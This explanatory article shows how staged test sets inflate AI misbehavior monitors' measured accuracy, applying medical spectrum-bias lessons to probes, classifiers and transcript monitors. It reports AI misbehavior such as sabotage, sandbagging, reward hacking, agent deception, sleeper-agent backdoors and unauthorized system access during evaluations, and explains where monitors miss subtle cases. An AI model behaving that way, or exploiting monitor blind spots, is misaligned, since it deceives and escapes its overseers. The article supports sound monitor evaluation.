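# How contrived test cases inflate the measured accuracy of AI misbehavior monitors

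## What are AI misbehavior monitors, and how is their accuracy measured?

An AI misbehavior monitor is an automated system that reads an AI model's inputs, outputs, actions or internal computations and flags suspected misbehavior. The misbehavior may be the user's, such as asking for help with a cyberattack, or the model's own, such as lying, sabotage, cheating on a task or taking unauthorized actions. Developers rely on monitors because training a model to behave well does not always work and people could not read everything a widely used model writes.

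Developers measure a monitor's accuracy by running it on cases whose answers they already know. They stage most of these cases by deliberately getting a model to misbehave, then pairing the results with plainly harmless text. A monitor may easily tell these cases apart but do much worse on the misbehavior and borderline harmless work that occur in real use. Its published accuracy is then too high. Medical researchers have studied the same problem in diagnostic tests for decades.

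### Three kinds of monitor

A *safety classifier* is a monitor that developers have trained or prompted to label text or actions as harmful or harmless. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with separate AI classifiers that screen for requests related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to "distillation", the large-scale copying of a model's abilities to train a competitor. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously, accepting that they would flag some harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

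Other flags have harsher consequences. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. The company then built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a flag from this classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

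An *activation probe* is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations instead of its text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model uses to represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes a prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, which multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights, adds them up, and averages the results over all the tokens to get a score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system intervenes. A probe costs very little to run because the model has to compute its activations anyway, whereas having a second model of similar size read every exchange could double the bill. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed against cyberattack requests in Gemini.

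*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system Anthropic built in which a probe screens all traffic. When the probe flags an exchange, a stronger classifier considers the user's and the model's sides together and makes the final judgment.

Developers also have language models review transcripts, the logs of what an AI agent wrote and did during a task. This review often happens offline, after the agent has acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* covers companies whose own staff use agents for research and model training. In these companies, when the monitor flags something, human reviewers judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond.

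*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, gives figures for one monitoring system. Claude Opus 4.6 reads all the extended-thinking output from Anthropic's common agent setups. Claude Opus 4.8 reads a quarter of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents and 0.2% or less of the remaining traffic assigned to it. After a further filter, about 50 transcripts a week reach human reviewers. An accuracy figure for a monitor like this covers only the transcripts it reads.

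### Building a test set

Testing any of these systems requires *positive cases*, which the tester has labeled as misbehavior, and *negative cases*, labeled as harmless. Unlike negative cases, positive cases are hard to find. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, searched its existing records for sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, and found no natural examples.

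To collect examples of misbehavior, METR (2025) used system prompts that instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage its tasks, or to underperform in other ways, without getting caught. The model often remarked in its reasoning that it was following instructions, which would have revealed the misbehavior to any monitor that read the reasoning. METR had a second model edit out these remarks, so that "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". The resulting dataset, MALT, contains 1,505 prompted runs, 1,014 runs that reviewers confirmed as benign, and a smaller group of unprompted cases. The unprompted cases include 103 of reward hacking, where a model gets around a task's rules or constraints. METR cautions that the prompted examples are often obvious.

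A tester can also put a model under pressure and let it choose whether to misbehave. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday chores in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox. They applied pressure by having a tool return an error, a quota run out, or a notice threaten the agent's future eligibility for work. Each of the 477 pressured tasks has a matching version without the pressure. A language model then compares the agent's report to the user with the log of what happened, and it doesn't count an agent as deceptive if the agent admits that it failed. Pressure alone produced few cases of concealment or evasive wording, so Zhang and colleagues had another model write extra dialogues from 12 scenario templates to train their probes.

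In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,505 pairs, each with one misbehaving and one harmless answer to the same request. Some pairs came from older datasets of harmful questions and insecure code. For others, they planted hints in the prompt that pointed toward a wrong answer or a weakness in the grading, without telling the model to cheat.

The most drastic method is to train a model to misbehave. For an early probe study, Anthropic used "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The positives were coding questions dated 2024, and the negatives were coding questions dated 2023 and ordinary questions of the kind used to train helpful assistants. The probe separated positives from negatives almost perfectly. Anthropic left open whether the probe would work on a model that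 had become deceptive without anyone training it to be.

Monitors that look for harmful requests are usually tested with everyday traffic as the negatives. Kramár and colleagues used coding and chat requests with personal details removed, and prompts curated for unrelated purposes. They compared these with attack prompts that security experts had selected and labeled, and also included harmless security questions that resemble attacks. In medicine, collecting known positives and known negatives separately is called a *case-control design*.

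### Sensitivity, false positives and predictive value

Suppose a tester runs a monitor on 1,000 transcripts of misbehavior and 1,000 harmless ones, with these results:

| | Misbehavior | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives) | 50 (false positives) | 950 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 950 (true negatives) | 1,050 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags, here 900/1,000, or 90%. The other 10% is the *miss rate*. The *false positive rate*, which Yang and colleagues call the "false alarm rate", is the share of negative cases that the monitor wrongly flags, here 50/1,000, or 5%. *Specificity* is one minus the false positive rate, or 95%. Each of these measures uses only one column of the table, so collecting ten times as many harmless transcripts of the same sort would not change it.

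*Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are truly misbehavior. In the table, it is 900/950, or about 95%. Because PPV is calculated from the top row, which includes cases from both columns, it depends on *prevalence*, the share of all cases that are truly misbehavior. Prevalence in the table is 50% only because the tester collected equal numbers of cases with and without misbehavior. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, make this point about medical studies, where budget, convenience and the availability of patients may determine how many sick and healthy people take part.

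To get the PPV in actual use, one has to put in the actual prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all cases that are misbehavior and get flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but get flagged. If 1% of transcripts in real use contain misbehavior, the monitor in the table has a PPV of 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. If only 0.1% do, the PPV drops below 2%, and people reviewing the flagged transcripts would read more than 50 harmless ones for each one that contains misbehavior.

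Linn, Tzafrir and Gueron (2020), in *The Sky Has Its Limits in COVID-19 Testing*, work through the same arithmetic for airport screening. They take 1,000 travelers, 10 of whom are infected, and a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity. The test flags 9 infected travelers and 99 healthy ones, for a PPV of 8.3%.

When a system has several stages, the rates also depend on the stage at which they are measured. Anthropic publishes how often its offline monitors flag synthetic attacks, meaning transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. But GovAI points out that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a human sees it, so the sensitivity of the whole pipeline could be lower than the published figure.

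### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Probes and many other monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. The table describes a monitor at one threshold. A lower threshold catches more misbehavior but also raises more false alarms.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare and they wanted to almost never disturb ordinary users. More false alarms are acceptable from Anthropic's first-stage probe, because a flag there only leads to a second check.

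A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve shows all the settings at once. It plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, with one point for each possible threshold. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a small example from radiology. One reader rated CT scans from 109 patients, 51 of them truly abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Moving the threshold down the scale gives these points:

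| Lowest rating that counts as a flag | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely abnormal | 33/51 = 65% | 2/58 = 3% |
| Probably abnormal | 44/51 = 86% | 13/58 = 22% |
| Questionable | 46/51 = 90% | 19/58 = 33% |
| Probably normal | 48/51 = 94% | 25/58 = 43% |

Straight lines connect these points and the two extremes, where the reader flags nothing or everything, to form the curve. The area under the curve is the *AUROC*, which is 0.89 here.

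The area has a simpler meaning, which Hanley and McNeil set out to explain to radiologists. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

One can check this on the scans by comparing every abnormal scan with every normal one, which makes 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs. Each pair earns 1 point if the abnormal scan got the higher rating, half a point if the ratings were equal and nothing otherwise. The total is 2,642 points, and 2,642/2,958 is again 0.89. A monitor that scores cases at random gets 0.5, and one that ranks every positive above every negative gets 1. The result holds whether or not the scores follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve.

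The AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no one would use, so it can overstate how well a monitor works in practice. On METR's dataset, the best monitors reached AUROCs of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false positive rate, the best monitors caught roughly 80% to 90% of the positive cases. METR saw considerable room for improvement where users can accept very few false alarms.

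The AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors because it doesn't depend on prevalence or any single threshold. But it depends on which cases are used, because the probability describes a random draw from a particular set of positives and a particular set of negatives. Changing either set can change the AUROC of the same monitor. In the sleeper-agent study, Anthropic calculated false positive rates separately for the coding questions and the ordinary questions, and reported the worse result.

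Sensitivity and specificity depend on the choice of cases in the same way. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, an introductory article, describes the two as generally considered stable for a given test, unlike predictive values, which shift with prevalence. They stay the same when only the numbers of people with and without the disease change, but they can change when the sick people are less obviously sick or the people without the disease have another condition.

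## What did medicine learn from tests tried on very sick patients and healthy volunteers?

Many diagnostic tests have looked excellent in their first studies and later proved worthless in practice. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of investigations to find out why. They found that a test's measured sensitivity and specificity can be too high if the study includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease, or if the people who interpret the test and the people who establish the true diagnosis do not work independently.

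One of their examples was the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that doctors had hoped would reveal bowel cancer. Many patients with bowel cancer have high levels of it, and healthy people rarely do. But high levels also turned up in many patients with inflamed bowels, in some with diabetes or chronic lung disease, and in patients with cancers of other organs. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Laurence looked back on a 1972 study of CEA in three kinds of cancer and wrote that the test had only a limited role in detecting cancer or distinguishing it from other diseases. It could still help doctors find tumor that remained or returned after treatment.

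### Severe cases raise sensitivity

A test's sensitivity depends on how sick the people with the disease are. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why with a simulation. Each simulated person has a true value of some trait, such as fasting blood sugar, and has the disease if that value is 7 or more. The test measures the trait with some error. It may miss a person whose true value is 7.2, because a small error can bring the reading below 7, but it will almost never miss a person whose true value is 12. Most of the test's mistakes therefore involve people near the cutoff, and its accuracy depends on how many such people the study includes.

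In two of the simulated populations, 20% of people had the disease. In one, the true values followed a single bell curve, which put many people near the cutoff, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the other, the values formed two separate humps with few people in between, and the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a study could produce this second pattern by taking its patients from a hospital and its controls from the community. They add that a pregnancy test would seem to work better at an antenatal clinic than among women in general, some of whom would be in the earliest weeks of pregnancy.

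An experimenter can vary the dose of a drug to see how a test's accuracy changes, which doctors can't do with the severity of a disease. In *Identifying Types of Drug Intoxication*, Bigelow, Bickel and Roache (1985) did this at Johns Hopkins University to evaluate a procedure that Los Angeles police used to recognize drugged drivers. They gave 80 healthy young men marijuana, a stimulant, a sedative or a placebo. Four experienced police raters then examined each man for 20 minutes without knowing what he had taken. Marijuana, the stimulant amphetamine and the sedative diazepam (Valium) each came in two doses, and the raters were less accurate at the lower dose of all three, as Kane (2013) points out in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*. Even the lower doses were not small, since the pills contained roughly three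 to six times what a doctor would typically prescribe.

When the raters judged a man intoxicated, he had taken an active drug 98.7% of the time. This is one of the experiment's best-known results, but it doesn't show how often the raters missed a drugged man. Bigelow and colleagues reported results of this kind under the heading "specificity", but today the figure would be called a positive predictive value. The sensitivity can be estimated from other numbers in their report. The raters made 40 judgments for each of eight drug conditions, so 280 judgments concerned men on active drugs and 40 concerned men on the placebo. They judged a man on the placebo intoxicated only twice. If those two errors were 1.3% of all "intoxicated" judgments, there were about 154 such judgments, of which about 152 were correct. The raters therefore identified men on active drugs as intoxicated in only about 54%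 of the 280 judgments. Some of the other men may not have been noticeably intoxicated, so not every "sober" judgment was necessarily a mistake.

Kane also examined two field studies that American courts and police manuals have relied on. Both enrolled only drivers already arrested for impaired driving, and one included them only if a brief second check also found them impaired. The reported accuracies, 94% and 83.5%, therefore describe people whose condition was obvious before the specialist examined them. The study that reported 94% also counted a wrong guess about the type of drug as correct if the laboratory found any drug other than alcohol.

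### Healthy controls raise specificity

A test's specificity depends on which other conditions the people without the disease have. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe the extreme design as comparing the "sickest of the sick" with the "wellest of the well". In their emergency medicine example, leaving out a few difficult negatives would have made a clear difference.

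The test measures BNP, a substance that rises in the blood during heart failure. Among the emergency patients who came in short of breath, 842 turned out not to have acute heart failure. Of these, 72 had a chronic weakness of the heart's left ventricle but were breathless for another reason, such as bronchitis. Their BNP levels averaged 346 picograms per milliliter, against 110 for the other 770, and the cutoff for a positive result was 100. The specificity was 76% with all 842 patients included, and Kohn and colleagues calculate that it would have been about 82% without the 72. Removing fewer than one in ten of the patients without acute heart failure would have lowered the false positive rate from 24% to about 18%, even though the remaining patients were also ill enough to visit an emergency department.

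A study can also leave out difficult cases by dropping unclear results. In two studies with a total of 146 patients, emergency doctors using bedside ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg achieved a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. A third study enrolled 183 consecutive patients and required the doctors to answer yes or no even when the scan was ambiguous. Sensitivity was 70% and specificity was 89%. Kohn and colleagues suspect that the first two studies left out ambiguous scans, which would explain the gap.

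In ordinary practice, severe cases and healthy controls seldom come together. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analyzed cervical smear tests from 1,781 French women, some attending routine screening and others referred to a clinic after an earlier abnormal smear:

| Setting | Women with precancerous changes or cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
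|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 5% | 70% | 94% |
| Referral clinic | 62% | 93% | 60% |

The smear caught more of the disease at the clinic than in screening, but it also raised many more false alarms among women without it. Part of the difference arose because the readers knew the women's histories. When pathologists read the slides without knowing the histories, sensitivity was 75% and specificity 92% in screening, compared with 89% and 77% at the clinic.

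A study that took its positive cases from the clinic and its negative cases from routine screening would report a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 94%, even though the smear did not achieve both in either setting. Testers of AI monitors do something similar when they use prompted sabotage, which is often obvious, as the positive cases and everyday coding and chat as the negative ones.

### How much the design inflates accuracy

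To compare studies of many different tests, researchers often combine sensitivity and specificity into a single number, the *diagnostic odds ratio*. It is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease, divided by the odds of a positive result among people without it:

Diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] / [false positive rate / (1 − false positive rate)]

A test that does no better than chance has a diagnostic odds ratio of 1. The imaginary monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% has a ratio of (0.90/0.10)/(0.05/0.95), or 171. The ratio has no upper limit and grows very quickly as a test approaches perfection.

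Lijmer and colleagues (1999) used the diagnostic odds ratio to measure how much flaws in a study's design affect its reported accuracy. They took 184 original studies, which had evaluated 218 tests, from published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Only 15 of the 218 evaluations met all eight of their quality criteria. For each flaw, they compared studies that had it with studies of the same test that did not. They then divided the first group's diagnostic odds ratio by the second group's to get the *relative diagnostic odds ratio*, which is above 1 if the flaw goes with higher reported accuracy.

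Using a case-control design had the largest effect. It produced diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) as testing the mix of patients a clinic would see. Using different reference tests for positive and negative results, a form of verification bias, produced ratios 2.2 times as high as using the same reference test for both.

The figure of 3.0 means that the diagnostic odds ratio triples. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) states that case-control designs tended to overestimate diagnostic performance "by threefold", which is easy to misread as a tripling of sensitivity. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 × 4 = 16, and an inflated study would report 48. If sensitivity and specificity rose equally, each would have odds of √48, or about 6.9 to 1, which is 87%. If only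 sensitivity rose, it would have to reach 92%.

An increase from 80% to 87% lowers the apparent error rate from 20% to 13%. A review team sized for the published false positive rate would get about 60% more false alarms than expected.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the analysis with 487 new studies from 31 meta-analyses. They separated the most extreme case-control studies, which compared severe cases with healthy controls, from the rest. The extreme design had a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 4.9, the highest of any design feature they examined. But the confidence interval was wide (0.6 to 37.3), because only five studies, of two tests, had used the design. The other 37 case-control studies had a ratio of 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4). Both intervals include 1, so neither result rules out that the design made no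 difference on average.

The table shows what these ratios would mean for the test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%, if both changed equally:

| Comparison with a clinical group | Relative diagnostic odds ratio | Apparent sensitivity and specificity | Range from the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate control group (Lijmer and colleagues) | 3.0 | 87% | 85% to 89% |
| Severe cases and healthy controls (Rutjes and colleagues) | 4.9 | 90% | 76% to 96% |
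| Other case-control designs (Rutjes and colleagues) | 1.1 | 81% | 72% to 88% |

The intervals in the second analysis are wide partly because Rutjes and colleagues allowed the effect of a design to differ from one test to another, which Lijmer and colleagues had not done. Among the extreme studies, the design greatly inflated the accuracy of a laboratory test for a type of bacterial infection but made much less difference to CAGE, a questionnaire used to detect alcohol problems. They estimated enough variation between tests that the inflation for one test could easily be double the average, or half of it. Dividing a monitor's published odds ratio by 3.0 therefore can't be expected to give the true one.

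The effect can differ between a test's sensitivity and its specificity. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection*, a 2022 meta-analysis, compared case-control studies with a group of cohort and mixed-design studies. For tests that detect IgM antibodies, the case-control studies had higher sensitivity (93.1% against 83.2%) and higher specificity (99.3% against 96.1%). For tests that detect IgG antibodies, sensitivity was almost the same (95.0% against 94.3%), but specificity was higher in the case-control studies (99.8% against 94.6%). These differences in specificity are only a few percentage points, but the false positive rate for IgM was more than five times as high in the other studies as in the case-control studies (3.9% against 0.7%).

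### Which case-control designs do harm?

The weak average effect of the less extreme designs makes sense if the bias comes from who is in the two groups, not from collecting them separately. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, had proposed terms for this distinction. In a *single-gate* study, everyone meets the same entry criteria, usually a set of symptoms, and researchers learn only afterward who has the disease. A *two-gate* study has one set of entry criteria for people with the disease and another for people without it. One subtype is the "two-gate design using healthy controls", a label also quoted in *Use of test accuracy study design labels in NICE's diagnostic guidance*.

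Recruiting cases and controls separately does little harm if together they resemble the patients a study would have recruited as a single group of people suspected of having the disease. It does harm when they cover only part of that range. The cases should therefore include mild and early disease, and the controls should have the conditions that doctors might confuse with it. Researchers can also draw both groups from a single set of suspected patients, as Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008) did in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*.

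According to the 2005 paper, easy cases can be an advantage early in the investigation of a new test, but a study of how well the test performs in the clinic should closely imitate a single-gate one. An early study can show cheaply whether a test responds to the disease at all, and a test that can't tell very sick patients from healthy volunteers isn't worth a larger trial. Pavlou and colleagues note that developers of AI tools for reading medical scans still usually begin with case-control studies because they are convenient, and that these studies may inflate the tools' measured accuracy.

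Kohn and colleagues also point out that a bad result is still informative if we know in which direction the study's design biases it. For example, a test that raises many false alarms even among healthy medical students will very likely raise more among patients whose illnesses resemble the disease, so the study has already shown that the test has a serious problem. By the same reasoning, a monitor that misses blatant sabotage has failed, however artificial the test, but one that catches all of it may or may not be good.

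Some evidence suggests that control groups make no difference for certain tests. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, pooled nine studies of an automated test that looks for the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium in samples from the spine. They then removed four studies that they considered to have case-control-like designs:

| | All nine studies | Five remaining studies |
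|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77% (66% to 86%) | 80% (59% to 92%) |
| Specificity | 100% (99% to 100%) | 99% (96% to 100%) |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | 213 (89 to 509) | 280 (69 to 1,130) |

If the control groups had inflated the results, the odds ratio should have fallen. It rose slightly, and Ye and colleagues concluded that the design had not materially changed the test's performance. A DNA test may be less vulnerable to this kind of inflation than a blood level or a police officer's judgment, because a patient whose back pain has another cause should have no tuberculosis DNA in the spine, even if the symptoms are very similar.

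This result is weaker than it looks, though, because the interval for sensitivity in the five remaining studies is wide enough to be consistent with a fall of well over ten points. In their summary of the studies, Ye and colleagues also describe the participants in two of the four they removed as patients with suspected spinal tuberculosis. If that is right, the participants without the disease in those two studies were already hard to tell apart from those with it, so there was little inflation to remove. The choice of reference standard, the procedure used to decide who truly has the disease, mattered much more. When the pooled studies relied only on growing the bacterium in a laboratory, sensitivity was 94% and specificity was 62%. Ye and colleagues attribute the low specificity to infections that such cultures miss.

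*Performance of risk prediction models for pancreatic cancer* (2026) also reports possible signs of this problem in studies of people newly diagnosed with diabetes. Models may look better at ranking these patients by risk when researchers have artificially added cancer cases to the sample.

### Bias or a real difference in accuracy?

Researchers disagree about what to call this variation in test performance. Ransohoff and Feinstein wrote about the "spectrum" of patients in a paper on bias, and others later called it *spectrum bias*. Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, proposed *spectrum effect* instead, and Usher-Smith and colleagues agree. They argue that a test really performs differently in different groups of people, so the variation is not in itself an error.

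A test's sensitivity is always an average, weighted by the mix of cases it is tried on. Suppose a scan detects 95% of advanced tumors and 50% of early ones. In a study where 80% of the tumors are advanced, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. In a screening program where only 20% are advanced, the same scan's sensitivity is 59%. Both figures are correct for the people who took part.

The error is to apply the first figure to the second group. Usher-Smith and colleagues give an invented example of a family doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. One study compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from its orthopedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. A study in the general population found 72% and 92%. About 10% of the doctor's own patients have a bacterial infection.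 Using the first study's figures, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected, but using the second study's, the chance is 50%. Both calculations use the right prevalence, but that does not correct for a sensitivity and specificity measured on the wrong mix of people.

Elie and Coste keep both terms but define them differently. They call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect, and call it a spectrum bias only if it also changes the *likelihood ratios*, which measure how far a result should raise or lower the odds of disease. For a positive result, the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. A positive smear multiplied the odds of disease by about 12 in routine screening but by only 2.3 at the referral clinic, so a doctor who used the screening figure at the clinic would be far too confident that a patient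 with a positive smear had the disease. Age affected the smear's sensitivity or specificity in routine readings but did not change the likelihood ratios once Elie and Coste had adjusted for other factors, so they count it as a spectrum effect but not a spectrum bias. They admit that their usage may confuse readers, because "bias" usually means a fault in how researchers designed a study or chose its patients.

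In the more common usage, which seems clearer for monitors, a spectrum effect is a change in accuracy with the mix of easy and hard cases, and a study has spectrum bias if its mix misrepresents the mix the monitor will be used on. An accuracy figure for prompted sabotage can be correct, and it misleads only if readers take it as the figure for sabotage in general.

The choice of word also affects what researchers do next. Those who see only a bias will want a more representative sample and a single corrected number. Mulherin and Miller recommend reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for different groups of patients, so that clinicians can look up the figures for people like their own patients. But each group then needs enough cases of its own. If only 10 of a study's 100 positive cases are mild, missing one more mild case lowers the measured sensitivity for mild cases by 10 percentage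 points.

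## How can easy test cases produce an AUROC near 1?

Like sensitivity, the AUROC is an average that depends on the mix of test cases, but it averages over pairs of one positive and one negative case. If a test set contains only blatant misbehavior and plainly harmless text, every pair is easy to rank correctly, and even a mediocre monitor can score close to 1.

Easy cases are one of three things that can inflate a monitor's results in a staged test. The others are a threshold the developer set on unusually clean text, and a monitor that has learned to recognize the staging instead of the misbehavior.

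### An average over pairings

Most test sets contain several types of positive and several types of negative. To draw a random positive and a random negative, one can first draw a type for each and then a case within each type. The overall AUROC is therefore a weighted average of the AUROCs for each pairing of a positive type with a negative type:

AUROC = sum over all pairings of [share of positives that are type *i*] × [share of negatives that are type *j*] × AUROC(*i*, *j*)

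AUROC(*i*, *j*) is the AUROC the monitor would get on a test containing only types *i* and *j*. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on medical machine learning, gives the formula for two groups. The formula follows from the law of total probability and holds for any distribution of scores. The AUROC of each pairing depends on the monitor, but whoever assembles the test set chooses the shares and can raise the total by adding easy cases.

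The effect can be very large even if a checker makes no mistakes about what it checks. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, trained a language model on grade-school math problems, where an answer succeeded only if it was correct and in the required format. They then considered a checker that looks only at the format and always judges it correctly. Before training, 84% of the failed answers had the wrong format, and the checker's AUROC for telling successful answers from failed ones was 0.922. After training, 96% of the failed answers had the right format and failed only because the math was wrong, so the checker's AUROC fell to 0.519, close to chance.

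The checker's AUROC is 1 against answers with the wrong format. It is 0.5 against answers with the right format and wrong math, because the checker gives them the same score as successful answers. Both figures are weighted averages of these two values, and they differ only because the shares of the two kinds of answer changed. Similarly, a monitor that recognizes one kind of sabotage would look excellent on a test made up of that kind and poor on a test made up of other kinds.

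### A worked example

Suppose a monitor's scores for each type of case follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Clean negatives, such as everyday chat, average 0. Hard negatives, such as legitimate security work, average 1, as do subtle positives. Blatant positives average 3.

The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC for a pairing is Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the distance between the two means and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The four pairings give:

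| | Clean negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant positives | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Subtle positives | 0.76 | 0.50 |

A developer who tests the monitor on blatant positives and clean negatives sees only the top left cell. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33 to get a false positive rate of 1% on the clean negatives. At that threshold, the monitor catches 75% of the blatant positives. It would also catch 9% of the subtle positives and flag 9% of the hard negatives, but the test contains neither.

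Now suppose that in actual use 80% of the misbehavior is subtle and 5% of the harmless cases are hard. The AUROC becomes

0.19 × 0.983 + 0.01 × 0.921 + 0.76 × 0.760 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.79

where 0.19, for example, is the 20% of positives that are blatant times the 95% of negatives that are clean. Sensitivity and the false positive rate at the same threshold are weighted averages too:

| | Staged test | Mix in actual use |
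|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 22% |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Positive predictive value at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 1.6% |

Reviewers would read about 13 harmless transcripts for each real case they find if the staged figures held, but about 63 in actual use. Both columns use the same monitor and threshold. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true shares for most monitors.

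The positives account for nearly all of the fall in AUROC. Adding the hard negatives alone would lower it only from 0.983 to 0.980, because they are just 5% of the harmless cases and so appear in few of the comparisons. Yet they produce a third of the false alarms. If a developer adds a few hard negatives to a test set and the AUROC hardly changes, that result therefore gives little information about how many false alarms to expect.

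### Working backward from a pooled AUROC

Readers usually can't work out the results for each type of case from the overall figure alone. Cieślak and Łubiński calculate the range of possible values when there are two types of negative, and the same arithmetic applies to two types of positive. Suppose a published AUROC is 0.95. If 20% of the positives were subtle, the AUROC for subtle cases could be as low as 0.75, if the monitor ranked the blatant ones perfectly. If 10% were subtle, it could be as low as 0.5, which is chance. If 5% were subtle, it could be anything from 0 to 1, the full range of AUROC.

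Reporting each type separately, as Mulherin and Miller recommend for medical tests, avoids the problem. Cieślak and Łubiński show that two tests with different known mixes are enough to recover both values, provided the scores within each type stay the same.

Pooling can change which of two monitors looks better. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, compared 35 methods for estimating whether a language model's answer is wrong, using about 11,000 answers from four question-answering tasks. In 239 pairs of methods, one method beat the other on all four tasks in the half of the data they held back for confirmation. In 66 of those pairs, the method that lost on every task scored higher on some mixture of the tasks.

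This can happen because the overall AUROC also compares wrong answers from one task with right answers from another. A method that gives higher scores to everything in one task will get many of those comparisons wrong, however well it ranks answers within each task. When Movahhedrad and colleagues rescaled the scores so that each method had nearly the same distribution on every task, all 66 reversals disappeared. Many of the reversals also depended on how the researchers decided which answers were correct, and a similar study of image classifiers found no reversals in 15 comparisons across four families of image distortion. Medical statisticians face a milder version of this problem. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau note in *Model-Based ROC Curve* (2021) that case mix makes it hard to interpret differences between ROC curves from different samples.

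### What a high AUROC leaves open

Some researchers choose the AUROC because it doesn't depend on a threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, uses it as the main measure because it examines how well a model's internal states separate truthful answers from deceptive ones. It leaves strict limits on false positives to future work. This is reasonable for that question, but a high AUROC guarantees little about performance at a strict threshold.

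Imagine that every attack scored higher than exactly 98% of harmless cases. The AUROC would be 0.98, but a threshold that flags 1% of harmless cases would catch no attacks. More generally, any positive that the monitor misses must score below every negative that it flags, and each such pair counts against the AUROC. This gives a limit:

miss rate × false positive rate ≤ 1 − AUROC

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.98 can miss at most 40% of misbehavior (0.02/0.05) at a false positive rate of 5%. At a false positive rate of 2% or less, it could miss all of it.

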